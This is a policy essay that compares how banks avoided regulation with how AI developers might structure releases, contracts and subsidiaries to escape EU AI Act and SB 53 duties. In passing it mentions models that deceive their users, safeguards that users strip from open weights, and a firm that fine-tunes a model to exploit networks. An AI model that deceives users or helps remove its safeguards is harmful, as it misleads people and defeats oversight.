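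Another option is to forbid a dangerous combination. Restoy mentions limits on audit firms that also want to sell consultancy. In *Big tech regulation*, Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022) consider something similar for large technology companies that offer financial services. These companies' subsidiaries often share customer data and computer systems. A law could make such a company separate its financial business from the rest and restrict what the two share, or it could let them stay together under rules for the whole group. Ehrentraud and colleagues call separation simpler and bolder, and group-wide rules more tailored.

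An AI law could likewise stop a developer from using the same model to write and check code that its safety depends on. This would be far cheaper than supervising the whole company, but it would work only for combinations already recognised as dangerous. Kress and colleagues point out that a run can have many possible causes, which suggests that any list of dangerous combinations would always be incomplete.

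### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's accounts record all its activities in money, so a regulator can compare them and set a minimum capital ratio. No common unit measures a model's capabilities, the quality of a developer's security and the loyalty of its staff. Duties on a whole AI developer would therefore have to consist largely of procedures, such as vetting staff and reporting incidents, and inspectors would have to judge whether the procedures were any good. That would make the duties less predictable than a capital requirement and easier to satisfy on paper.

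Capital also absorbs a bank's losses after a failure, whatever the cause, and AI has no close equivalent. A developer with $10 billion in reserve could compensate some of the victims if someone stole and misused its model, but it couldn't get the weights back. AI rules therefore have to prevent more of the failures, and regulators know less about what those failures will look like.

Finance and AI also differ in how a company's problems harm other people. Financial regulators worry mainly about a firm collapsing or being unable to carry on its business. An AI developer could lose its model weights to a spy, or release a model that deceives its users, even in its most profitable year. Entity-based regulation of AI would therefore have to focus on whether the company's internal controls work, since its financial health would reveal little about them.

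Activities, rather than size, usually trigger bank regulation. Restoy explains that the law defines a bank by what it may do, which is to take deposits and give credit, and a small bank needs a licence as much as a large one does. Size mostly determines how strict the rules are. An AI law could likewise apply to any company that both trains frontier models and uses them in its own research, whatever it spends. This trigger would match the dangerous combination more closely than a spending threshold would. But a company could try to avoid it by leaving the training to a partner it doesn't control, so that each performs only one of the two activities.

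## How financial firms moved around regulatory boundaries

For decades, financial firms have moved business to other entities to escape rules, much as an AI developer might leave its training to a partner. Because banks publish detailed accounts, economists can often measure how much business moved and who kept the risk.

### Two ways out of a rule

In 2014 the IMF published a grid for regulators of shadow banking (lending and similar business outside ordinary banks). Each row is a type of firm and each column is an activity, so a rule for one type of firm covers a single row and a rule for one activity covers a single column. Firms can avoid the first kind of rule by moving the activity to a type of firm that the rule doesn't cover, and the second kind by switching to a different activity with much the same economic result.

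Suppose a country limits mortgages to 80% of a home's value, but only for banks. A buyer who wants to borrow $360,000 against a $400,000 house can't get the loan from a bank, so she gets it from a mortgage company. The loan is just as risky as it would have been from a bank. Borio and colleagues note that regulators may still have a reason to limit only banks if a bank's losses would do more damage to the financial system.

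The country then extends the limit to every mortgage lender. A property company responds by buying the house and selling it to her in instalments. She pays $40,000 of the $400,000 price at the start and moves in, still owing $360,000. She makes monthly payments for 25 years and receives the title at the end. Nobody has made a mortgage loan, so the limit does not apply. To cover this deal, the legislature would have to define the activity by its economic result, perhaps as any arrangement for paying for a home over time.

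An employer makes the first of these moves when it hands its hiring software to a recruitment agency. It could make the second by replacing the ranking of applicants with a list of "suggested matches".

The IMF concluded that effective regulation has to cover both entities and activities, but US financial law often doesn't. Kress and colleagues explain that a firm's charter often determines which rules apply to it, so investment banks, insurers and commercial banks can face different restrictions.

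### Conduits that left the risk with the banks

In the years before the 2008 crisis, large banks held assets through separate companies called conduits. A conduit bought assets such as mortgage securities, which typically matured in three to five years, and paid for them by selling commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days. It therefore had the same weakness as the finance company with long loans and overnight debt, except that a bank had promised to rescue it.

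Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied nearly every conduit that operated between 2001 and 2009. They concluded that banks used conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold while keeping the risk.

To persuade investors to buy the commercial paper, banks guaranteed repayment, and the type of guarantee determined how much capital they had to hold. Under a "credit guarantee", the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank still held them. Under a "liquidity guarantee", the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and required far less capital.

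Banks defined default in a way that made this difference almost meaningless. Assets might count as in default only after a slow-moving measure, such as the share of late payments, passed a set level. The paper fell due within weeks, so investors could almost always collect from the bank before that happened.

Suppose a bank normally needs capital worth 8% of a $1 billion portfolio. Under the rule that US regulators adopted in July 2004, its options would have looked like this:

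| Where the assets are | Capital the bank needs | Who bears a large loss |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $80 million | The bank |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $80 million | The bank |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee | $8 million | Almost always the bank |
| Sold to investors without a guarantee | None | The investors |

To test whether banks set up conduits to save capital, Acharya and colleagues looked at which banks used them. Among 126 large banks, those with less equity relative to their assets relied more on conduits with liquidity guarantees. These conduits averaged 25% of a bank's equity, and the figure was about 10 percentage points lower for banks whose equity ratio was one standard deviation higher. There was no such pattern for conduits with credit guarantees, which carried nearly the same risk but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required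 full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

In August 2007, after BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, many investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues put at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Citigroup had sponsored conduits slightly larger than its core regulatory capital.

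The capital requirement that the banks avoided depended largely on legal form, namely which company held the assets and what kind of guarantee the contract described.

### How banks got around a test of risk

Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had used similar structures to hide its debts. After Enron, the US accounting standards board issued rules in 2003 that generally put a conduit on the books of the company that bore its risks and rewards. This was a test of substance, but it depended on a number that banks could manipulate.

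A bank could keep a conduit off its books by selling the conduit's expected loss to someone else. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Default rates had been very low, so the expected loss was small. For a conduit with $10 billion of assets, it might be 0.1%, or $10 million. The bank could sell notes that absorbed the first $10 million of losses. If the assets then lost 5% of their value, the noteholders would lose $10 million and the bank would have to cover the other $490 million.

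Thirteen banks reported restructuring conduits to avoid the accounting rule. Citibank did this for two large conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

Bank regulators then made avoidance easier with a July 2004 rule that let banks leave conduits out of their main capital calculation, even when accounting rules required banks to include them on their books. The paper with liquidity guarantees issued by commercial banks' conduits grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

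Four US agencies ended this exclusion in January 2010. Their rule, the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2010), also lets a regulator treat a separate company as part of the bank for capital purposes if the bank is exposed to its risks, even where accounting standards treat the two as separate. The agencies had learned that contracts understated those risks, because some banks had supported such companies without being obliged to, partly to protect their reputations. Most commenters on the proposal wanted at least three years to adjust, but the agencies allowed one year.

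This power is harder to avoid than the accounting test because a bank can't escape it by selling a fixed share of the risk. But it is less predictable and has no effect unless a regulator uses it. An AI regulator could use a similar power for partnerships, such as a cloud company's 20% stake in an independent laboratory. The regulator could count the two companies together without proving control if the cloud company had the most to gain from the laboratory's work.

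### Mortgages that moved to non-bank lenders

Business can also move without any company restructuring. If new rules make a loan too expensive for a bank, the bank can turn the customer away and a competitor the rules don't cover can lend to her.

Non-bank lenders' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) investigated how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from technology. They compared places that were affected to different degrees by four increases in the regulatory burden on banks, including tighter capital requirements and more lawsuits over mortgages.

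Suppose a new requirement is costly for a bank that dominates lending in one county but hardly affects the main bank in the next county. If non-banks then grow faster in the first county, the requirement is a likely cause. Better online applications are less likely to explain the difference, because borrowers in both counties can use them.

The comparisons between places showed that banks cut back more where they faced tighter constraints, and that non-banks partly replaced them. The researchers then used a model of the mortgage market to attribute about 60% of non-banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. These shares are less certain than the comparisons. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reports that a 2017 draft attributed up to 55% to regulation and 35% to technology.

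Buchak, Matvos and colleagues later found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affect lending significantly more than changes in capital requirements do. Capital requirements may therefore affect who makes a loan more than whether anyone makes it.

In this case, being a bank triggered the obligations, and the gap was only partly closed. Some rules now apply to a loan whether or not the lender is a bank. Kress and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the crisis, largely regulates consumer credit as an activity. Nonbank lenders are still not subject to banks' capital requirements, though the full requirements may not suit them because they take no deposits.

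Regulators may also be able to influence non-bank lenders through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the mortgage market. Online non-bank lenders relied almost entirely on these two companies, so conditions on which loans the companies will buy could affect lenders that bank regulation doesn't cover.

Heavy duties on large AI developers could similarly move work to smaller competitors. An aggregation rule wouldn't prevent this, because the competitors would be separate companies. The public would be safer only if the smaller companies' models were less dangerous.

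### Banks that stay below an asset threshold

A company can also avoid a size trigger by staying below it. The Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further rules above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found an unusually large number of banks just below both thresholds. The Act is by far the most likely cause, because the paper found no such excess before the Act, or around $20 billion and $40 billion, which had no legal significance.

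The amount of crowding can show what banks think the rules cost, because a bank wouldn't give up much business to avoid a trivial expense. Alvero and colleagues estimated that crossing the $10 billion threshold cost a bank the equivalent of 0.41% of its annual profits, and that crossing the $50 billion threshold cost another 0.11%. Banks' annual profits averaged 1.6% of their assets, so the total for a bank with $50 billion would be:

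*$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million a year*

That would pay for about 52 compliance officers, but it is much less than banks' own estimates. Legislators should probably be sceptical when AI companies estimate the cost of a proposed safety law.

The same figures give a rough idea of which banks would shrink. A bank just above $10 billion would save about $660,000 a year by dropping below the threshold. If all its assets earned the average profit, a bank with $10.02 billion would lose $320,000 a year by shedding $20 million of them, so it would be better off shrinking. A bank with $10.2 billion would lose $3.2 million, so it would be better off complying. In practice, more banks would probably shrink, because a bank can shed its least profitable assets first.

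Crowding below a threshold is a milder problem than the conduits were, because a bank that sheds assets to stay below $10 billion does become smaller, while a bank with a conduit still had the risk. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the indirect cost to businesses that depend on bank loans was modest, equivalent to a 0.02% tax on their output. In their simulation, banks above $50 billion gained market share despite facing the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered.

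Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, and the crowding fell significantly. The change reduced the incentive to stay below the thresholds but gave up some of the regulation. A legislature that wanted to keep the regulation could instead phase in the duties as a company grew, so that a small increase in size never raised its costs sharply. The revenue and spending thresholds in AI laws could also cause crowding, although there are too few large developers to detect it statistically.

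### Crypto services with nobody in charge

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended them to crypto businesses in 2018. The standards apply based on what a company does, such as exchanging, transferring or safeguarding crypto-assets for customers, even if it calls itself a software developer.

Decentralised finance (DeFi) is harder to fit into this definition because it uses programs on a blockchain to carry out trades and loans automatically, and some services claim to have no company behind them. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026) updates its 2021 guidance on these services. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* explains that FATF's standards apply if an identifiable person or entity has "control or sufficient influence"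 over a service, even if the service calls itself decentralised.

FATF (2026), in its July update on how countries apply the standards, divides DeFi services into three categories. Suppose a program lets people swap one crypto-asset for another, and a digital key allows whoever holds it to change the program:

- **Identifiable controllers:** Known founders hold the key. The standards apply to the service.
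- **Hidden controllers:** Somebody holds the key, but nobody can readily find out who. The standards still apply, but a regulator doesn't know whom to license.
- **No controllers:** The founders have destroyed the key, and nobody else can control the program. The standards don't apply, although FATF wants countries to reduce the risks in other ways.

HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup* (2026) notes that FATF lists signs of control both on the blockchain and outside it. For example, a regulator might check who can change a program's fees and who pays the people who maintain its website.

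Few countries have put this into practice. In FATF's update, 44 of 142 jurisdictions reported that their measures to reduce risk apply to DeFi. Only four require DeFi services to obtain a licence or register, and only two have licensed or registered one. About 93% of the jurisdictions surveyed have not implemented the standards for the DeFi services that they cover, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF report on regulatory challenges from decentralised finance* (2026).

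Countries have made more progress with conventional crypto businesses than with DeFi. In FATF's survey, 83% of respondents had passed laws for its "travel rule", which requires these businesses to send information about the payer and recipient along with a transfer. Almost half of the jurisdictions with such laws had not yet taken supervisory or enforcement action under them. Still, the large difference suggests that a big part of the problem with DeFi is finding someone to hold responsible. A regulator can easily observe a swap on a public blockchain, but it can't license a service until it knows who runs it.

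Other crypto businesses avoid national rules by operating from abroad. More than a third of the jurisdictions with licensing or registration systems now require certain offshore businesses to get a license or register. This makes a company's address less important, but it doesn't help if nobody knows who runs the service.

The exemption for services without controllers may also encourage founders to give up control. If they destroy the key to avoid the standards, nobody can fix a flaw in the program or block a thief from using it. The service might then be more dangerous than one with a known owner, yet have fewer legal duties.

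FATF's partial solution is to rely on businesses that regulators can identify. It recommends that crypto businesses assess their exposure to DeFi services and try to reduce the risk. A thief can swap stolen coins through a program that nobody controls, but will usually want to turn them into ordinary money eventually. An exchange that checks where the coins came from can refuse to buy them.

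## Open-weight releasers and contractors

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of it, much as the founders of a crypto service do when they destroy its controlling key, after which nobody can repair the program. Contractors pose a related problem, because a laboratory that trains a model for a customer may have nothing more to do with it after delivery. In both cases, regulators applying a law can correctly identify a dangerous system and still find nobody able to make it safer.

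### What a releaser controls

Before publication, a developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse some requests, tests it and decides whether to release it. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can also later block a customer, add a filter or quickly withdraw the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies others download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and train away its refusals. If a flaw turns up, the developer can still issue a warning and a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason not to.

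Regulators also have limited power to recall published weights. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman, who said in September that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The provider of an online model could comply by switching it off. A recall of published weights might stop the releaser from distributing more copies, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already have.

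Open-weight models are now capable enough for this to matter. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December, with scores for it and for rivals that include China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 from France and two of Anthropic's closed models:

| Model | Weights | Amazon's own software tasks | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
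| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | Closed, current generation | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 40.8 | 60.1 | 9.0 |

Ergo and Kimi beat the older closed model on all three tests, though they are far behind the newer one on science. The tests measure useful work, not danger, but a model that is good at repairing software may also be good at attacking it. No developer can cut off somebody who runs Ergo or Kimi on their own machines.

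### The EU's open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act gives providers of some open models lighter duties. Under the current text of *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, they don't have to keep technical records for the authorities on how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. They also don't have to prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems. Under Article 54, an exempt provider outside the EU doesn't need a representative there. Exempt providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

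None of these exemptions covers a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, even if the weights are public. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a provider can't escape the classification by pointing to its safeguards. This rule makes sense for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

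Some of the systemic-risk duties don't suit an open-weight model. The provider must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view includes its time in use. A releaser can keep testing the model but has few ways to reduce a risk in copies it doesn't control. Protecting the weights from theft also achieves little once anyone can download them. Most of the benefit of these duties therefore has to come before release.

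The Commission's way of counting compute may let developers avoid the systemic-risk category. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, it doesn't have to count the compute that trained the large model. Suppose it trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps that model private, and uses another 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a smaller model for release. The smaller model could fall below the threshold while keeping much of the larger model's ability. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate any non-public training data. The Commission could also designate the smaller model individually, but only after somebody had noticed the problem.

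### Which licences qualify

The exemptions depend partly on legal form, because the licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines allow the licence to require users to credit the developer or to share their versions on similar terms. It can also proportionately restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use, or if it requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users.

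The developer must not charge for the model. The Commission counts some indirect arrangements as charging, such as letting academics use a model for free while businesses pay, or requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than security. The developer may charge for optional support. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

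Amazon's Ergo probably doesn't qualify. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that people can run, modify and redistribute it without a licence fee. But a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to Ergo as a model service if it and its affiliates have gross revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. This requirement is close to the commercial restrictions that the Commission rules out. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) also concludes that the licence is generous but not open source.

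The licence may not matter if Ergo has systemic risk. KIberblick reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so 30 trillion tokens would require:

*6 × 55 billion × 30 trillion = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP*

A little more training data than that would take Ergo over the threshold, and Amazon would have the full duties whatever the licence. Below the threshold, Amazon could probably gain the exemptions by deleting the $20 million clause, although the model would be just as dangerous.

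inno3's *Open source and AI* warns of "open washing", in which developers present models as open but restrict their use. The guidelines deal with the most obvious cases. inno3's other complaint is harder to answer, since even a licence that qualifies doesn't guarantee access to the training data or make it practical to reproduce the model.

### Free components and free models

Article 25(4) requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. In the AI Act Service Desk's text, suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model.

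A vendor of hiring software might use a free program to extract text from CVs and a free general-purpose model to rank the applicants. The volunteer who maintains the text program has no obligations to the vendor, but the model's releaser appears to need a written agreement with the vendor, even if Article 53 exempts the releaser from preparing documentation for companies that use the model.

This distinction is reasonable, because the vendor can inspect the code of a text extractor but can't work out from a model's weights how someone trained it. In practice, though, thousands of companies might download the model without telling the releaser, and the releaser might also argue that publishing a file is not the same as supplying a customer. Standard terms that accompany the download could solve much of this problem, and the AI Office has the power to recommend voluntary ones.

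### Equal duties or lighter ones

The argument for equal duties is that a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether people download it or pay for access. It may be more dangerous as a download, because nobody can monitor it or restore its safeguards.

Supporters of lighter duties reply that open models aid research and that outsiders can examine them. The Commission gives both reasons for the exemptions. Teichmann adds that it is impractical to hold developers to some duties once a model is "in the wild", so the burden moves to whoever deploys it. Developers also don't choose what later users do with their models.

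Openness only partly justifies the EU's exemptions. Researchers with a model's weights can run tests that they couldn't run on a closed model, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found. The Commission keeps the duties on copyright and training data because publishing a model may reveal little about either, and the same reasoning applies to the developer's safety tests.

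The argument from control is stronger, but it supports lighter duties only after release. Engineers test a satellite more thoroughly than a car because they can't bring it back for repairs. Likewise, a developer that can't correct its mistakes after release has more reason to look for them beforehand.

Heavier duties before release might lead a university group not to publish a small model, and other researchers would lose access to something fairly harmless. Teichmann warns that a broad exemption could leave powerful models unregulated, while a narrow one could deter useful open releases. The best compromise is to make the heavier duties depend on a model's capability, which the EU roughly does by excluding systemic-risk models from its open-source exemption.

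### A small firm with a dangerous product

Suppose a four-person firm downloads a coding model with systemic risk. It uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune the model to find weaknesses in computer networks and write programs that exploit them, then sells the tool online. Security consultants want to use it to test their clients' defences, and criminals want it too.

The firm falls far short of the Commission's criterion for becoming the provider of a modified model. Even under the fixed fallback figure, it would need more than three thousand times as much compute. It provides an AI system, but tools for attacking networks don't obviously belong to any of the Act's listed high-risk areas. The firm might therefore have no duty under the AI Act to test its product for this danger, even though it could break criminal law by knowingly helping thieves.

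The model's original provider does have duties. The Commission makes those who modify a model extensively responsible for it because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will alter the risk. This implies that the provider should anticipate smaller changes, including the firm's. It could have tried similar fine-tuning before release and measured how well the resulting model attacked networks, but it can't stop the firm after release.

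So the developer and the firm both have to act, at different times. The developer should test what cheap fine-tuning can make the model do while it can still withhold the weights. The firm should check who its customers are and keep records of what they do, since only the firm deals with them. The firm can't make up for a developer's failure to test, because anyone it turns away could download the original model and repeat the firm's work.

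It may also be unclear whether California's SB 53 covers the firm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. If the downloaded model was already above the law's compute threshold, a regulator could argue that the firm has trained a frontier model, while the firm would say that it only adjusted one. Even if the law covered the firm, only the lighter duties would apply, because the firm's revenue is small.

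### A licence that excludes Europe

A developer can also pass its duties to a company that cannot perform them. Suppose an American laboratory's licence clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU. A five-person firm obtains the model in the United States, builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

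The firm would then have to document how the laboratory trained the model, but it has no way of knowing this. It couldn't use the open-source exemptions, because a licence that bars Europeans from using the model isn't free and open-source. If the model posed systemic risk, five people would have to assess and reduce dangers that the laboratory employs teams to study.

The rule has a good purpose. A laboratory that has clearly stayed out of Europe shouldn't come under European law just because someone else ignored its licence, and without the rule nobody would be responsible for the model there. The firm could also have picked a different model. In practice the rule works as a ban on using models whose developers have excluded the EU, and the law would be clearer if it said so.

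### Commissioned training

Contractors raise the same question about who can perform a duty, but contractors and their clients know each other and can put their arrangements in writing. The Act defines a provider to include anyone who "has" a model developed, so a bank is the provider if it pays a laboratory to train a general-purpose model and sells the model under the bank's name.

The definition leaves out the laboratory, which chose the data and ran the tests. Article 53 gives the documentation duties to the provider and doesn't mention contractors. The bank therefore has to require the laboratory by contract to hand over the records, preferably before the final payment. If the contract lacks this term and the laboratory closes, the bank still has the duties but may be unable to perform them.

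It can also be unclear who commissioned what. Fabiano notes that the phrase about having a system developed requires careful analysis of how much control or involvement is enough. Three versions of the bank's deal show why:

1. The bank specifies the model, owns it and sells it under its own name. The bank is the provider.
2. The laboratory develops its own model and licenses it to the bank as the first customer. The laboratory is the provider, because it was the first to make the model available.
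3. The bank pays for the training and has exclusive use for a year, after which the laboratory can sell the model to others. Either could plausibly be the provider.

The work might be the same in all three versions. In the third, the parties could use the contract to assign the role to whichever of them could fill it more cheaply, unless regulators looked at who made the important decisions.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that a bank that commissions a model may have to meet the duties even if it uses the model only in-house. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that decides which customers get loans would therefore count, while one that only tidies the minutes of staff meetings might not.

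### Outsourced fine-tuning and cloud hosting

If a bank hires a contractor to fine-tune somebody else's model, the original developer usually remains the model's provider. Problems could arise if the bank divides the work, so that one contractor uses a fifth of the original training compute and a second then uses another fifth. Each is below the one-third criterion, but together they use two-fifths. The criterion refers only to the compute used for "the modification", but adding the two amounts would be the better reading because the bank commissioned the whole modification.

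Developers can use contracts to protect themselves from what modifiers do. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests terms such as audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation if a modifier's breach leads to a fine. It warns that such terms could cause problems for open-source models. A releaser that restricts fine-tuning to keep some control may lose the open-source exemptions, unless the restriction is a narrow safety measure of the kind the Commission accepts.

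A cloud company that rents out the computers for a training run is not the model's provider, because it neither develops the model nor commissions someone else to develop it. Under the guidelines, a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to a repository that another company runs.

Companies that host open models may still be the best placed to carry legal duties after release. Even at four bits per parameter, Ergo's weights would take up about 550 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users will pay someone else to run the model. A host could block an abusive customer, much as the developer of a closed model can. Amazon's $20 million clause already singles out larger hosts for commercial reasons, and a legislature could do the same for safety.

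Such a duty would have gaps. A company that only rents out hardware sees much less of what its customers do than one that runs the model for them. A well-funded group could buy its own hardware, and smaller models wouldn't need a host.

### The same arrangements under SB 53

When a bank commissions a laboratory to train a model, the laboratory has "trained" it under California's law, and the bank may have "initiated" the training. Both could be frontier developers, so the law is less likely than the EU's to leave out the party with the technical knowledge. This applies only above the law's compute threshold, which few customers would pay a contractor to reach.

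| Arrangement | Provider of the model in the EU | Frontier developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank orders a model and sells it under its own name | The bank | The laboratory, and arguably the bank |
| A laboratory sells the bank a model it developed for itself | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| A contractor fine-tunes another developer's model for the bank | Usually still the original developer | The original developer; the others' position is unclear |
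| A cloud company rents out computers for training | Not the cloud company | Probably not the cloud company |

SB 53's revenue test could still give the heavier duties to the less capable party. If the laboratory has revenue of $60 million and the bank has $20 billion, only the bank could be a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework. The bank would then have to write a framework for work the laboratory does. If a court decided that paying for the training didn't amount to initiating it, neither company would have to publish one.

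Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law also protects certain employees of frontier developers who act as whistleblowers. An outside firm that tests models for a developer may be the first to find a serious problem, but its staff are not the developer's employees and might not have this protection. If they do not, a developer could reduce its exposure to whistleblowers by outsourcing its safety tests.

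### Work for a government

The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities. If a benefits office pays a contractor to build software that decides claims, then puts the software into service under its own name, the office is the provider, as a private employer would be.

The rules are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because placing one on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A ministry that commissions a model for its own staff isn't obviously engaged in commerce. The Commission's example of internal uses that affect people's rights suggests the model may be covered anyway. The contractor might also be the provider, since it supplied the model for payment, but it could argue that the model never carried its name.

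The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on how a system is used, and it covers a private contractor as well as a ministry. If a police force later used the same software to investigate burglaries, the exclusion would no longer apply. By then, the contractor might have finished its work and deleted its records.

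A US federal agency that ordered a frontier model might have "initiated" its training under SB 53. But states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, so California would have to regulate the contractor instead. That could work well for testing before delivery but would work badly for controlling how the agency used the model, particularly if the contractor no longer had access to it.

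### Duties that somebody can carry out

A trigger based on function can establish that the small firm's hacking tool and the benefits office's software are dangerous enough to regulate. Legislators still have to determine separately for each duty who has the training records, who can retrain the model or who can see what users are doing.

Cost is one guide to who should run a test. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on the same open model, and testing the model for a hidden flaw costs €50,000. If each company has to run the test, they spend €100 million in total, while the releaser could run it once and publish the result. But the releaser can't check whether 2,000 different products treat their users fairly, so each company should still test its own product for that.

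The law can require a releaser to test a model before publishing it and a contractor to hand over its records before leaving. If either duty begins only when something goes wrong, the releaser or contractor may no longer have the model or may no longer exist.

Where nobody can perform a positive duty, such as documenting how a model was trained, the law can forbid using the model for certain purposes instead. Complying with a ban takes no special skill, since an employer that can't find out whether a downloaded model is safe for ranking applicants can still decide not to rank them with it. Such a ban would stop some useful products, so it makes sense only for uses where a mistake does serious harm.

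Bans have little effect on people whom regulators can't identify. If an anonymous person fine-tunes a downloaded model to attack hospitals, the attack is illegal under almost any law, but the regulator has nobody to instruct. It can only rely on what the model's developer did before release and on how well the hospitals protect themselves.

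## One AI product under four kinds of trigger

A regulator may never find an anonymous person who fine-tunes a downloaded model. It can easily find a large company with offices and customers, but the company can reorganise until a law no longer applies to it. How much it has to reorganise depends on what triggers the law's obligations, and this section compares four kinds of trigger using one invented company.

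### Six moves by an invented company

Suppose that Fennick, a company that doesn't exist, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. It uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, then builds an agent on it that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the best ones to interview. Employers in Europe and the United States buy the agent under Fennick's name. Four kinds of rule could apply:

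- **Role:** Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, they will place most of the duties for a hiring system on its provider.
- **Use:** Colorado's new law gives duties to employers whose software materially influences hiring decisions.
- **Capability:** An invented rule covers anyone who trains a model that can break into computer networks without expert help, or who pays for its training. Fennick's model can do this.
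- **Spending:** Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

Fennick tries six moves, one at a time. The table shows who has the main duties after each one. "Text" means a statute's wording settles the answer, and "reasoning" means a court could plausibly disagree. Every answer in the last two columns is marked "reasoning" because neither rule is law.

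| Fennick's move | Role (EU) | Use (Colorado) | Capability | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fennick (text) | The employer (text) | Fennick | Fennick |
| Splits its spending among three subsidiaries, at $400 million each | The subsidiary that sells the agent (text) | The employer (text) | The subsidiary that trains the model | Nobody, on a literal reading |
| Has a contractor train the model | Fennick (text) | The employer (text) | Fennick and the contractor | Fennick, unless it buys a finished model |
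| Sells the agent under a customer's brand | The customer (text), though a contract might change this (reasoning) | The employer (text) | Fennick | Fennick |
| Declares hiring out of scope in its terms | Fennick, if it still advertises the agent for hiring (text); otherwise probably the employer (reasoning) | The employer (reasoning) | Fennick | Fennick |
| Releases the weights and lets others build the agent | Whoever builds and sells the agent (text) | The employer (text) | Fennick, but it can do little after release | Fennick |
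| Moves the developer abroad | Fennick (text) | The employer (text) | Unclear | Unclear |

### Where each trigger gives way

Colorado's law places the main duties on the employer from the start, so Fennick has little to avoid under the use trigger. The law covers the employer whatever Fennick does, which makes this trigger look like the strongest of the four. The employer's duties are mostly to inform applicants. Nobody has to check whether the model can also break into networks, and an employer would be the wrong party to ask. The disclaimer row is less certain than the rest of the column because Colorado's law excludes some general-purpose assistants.

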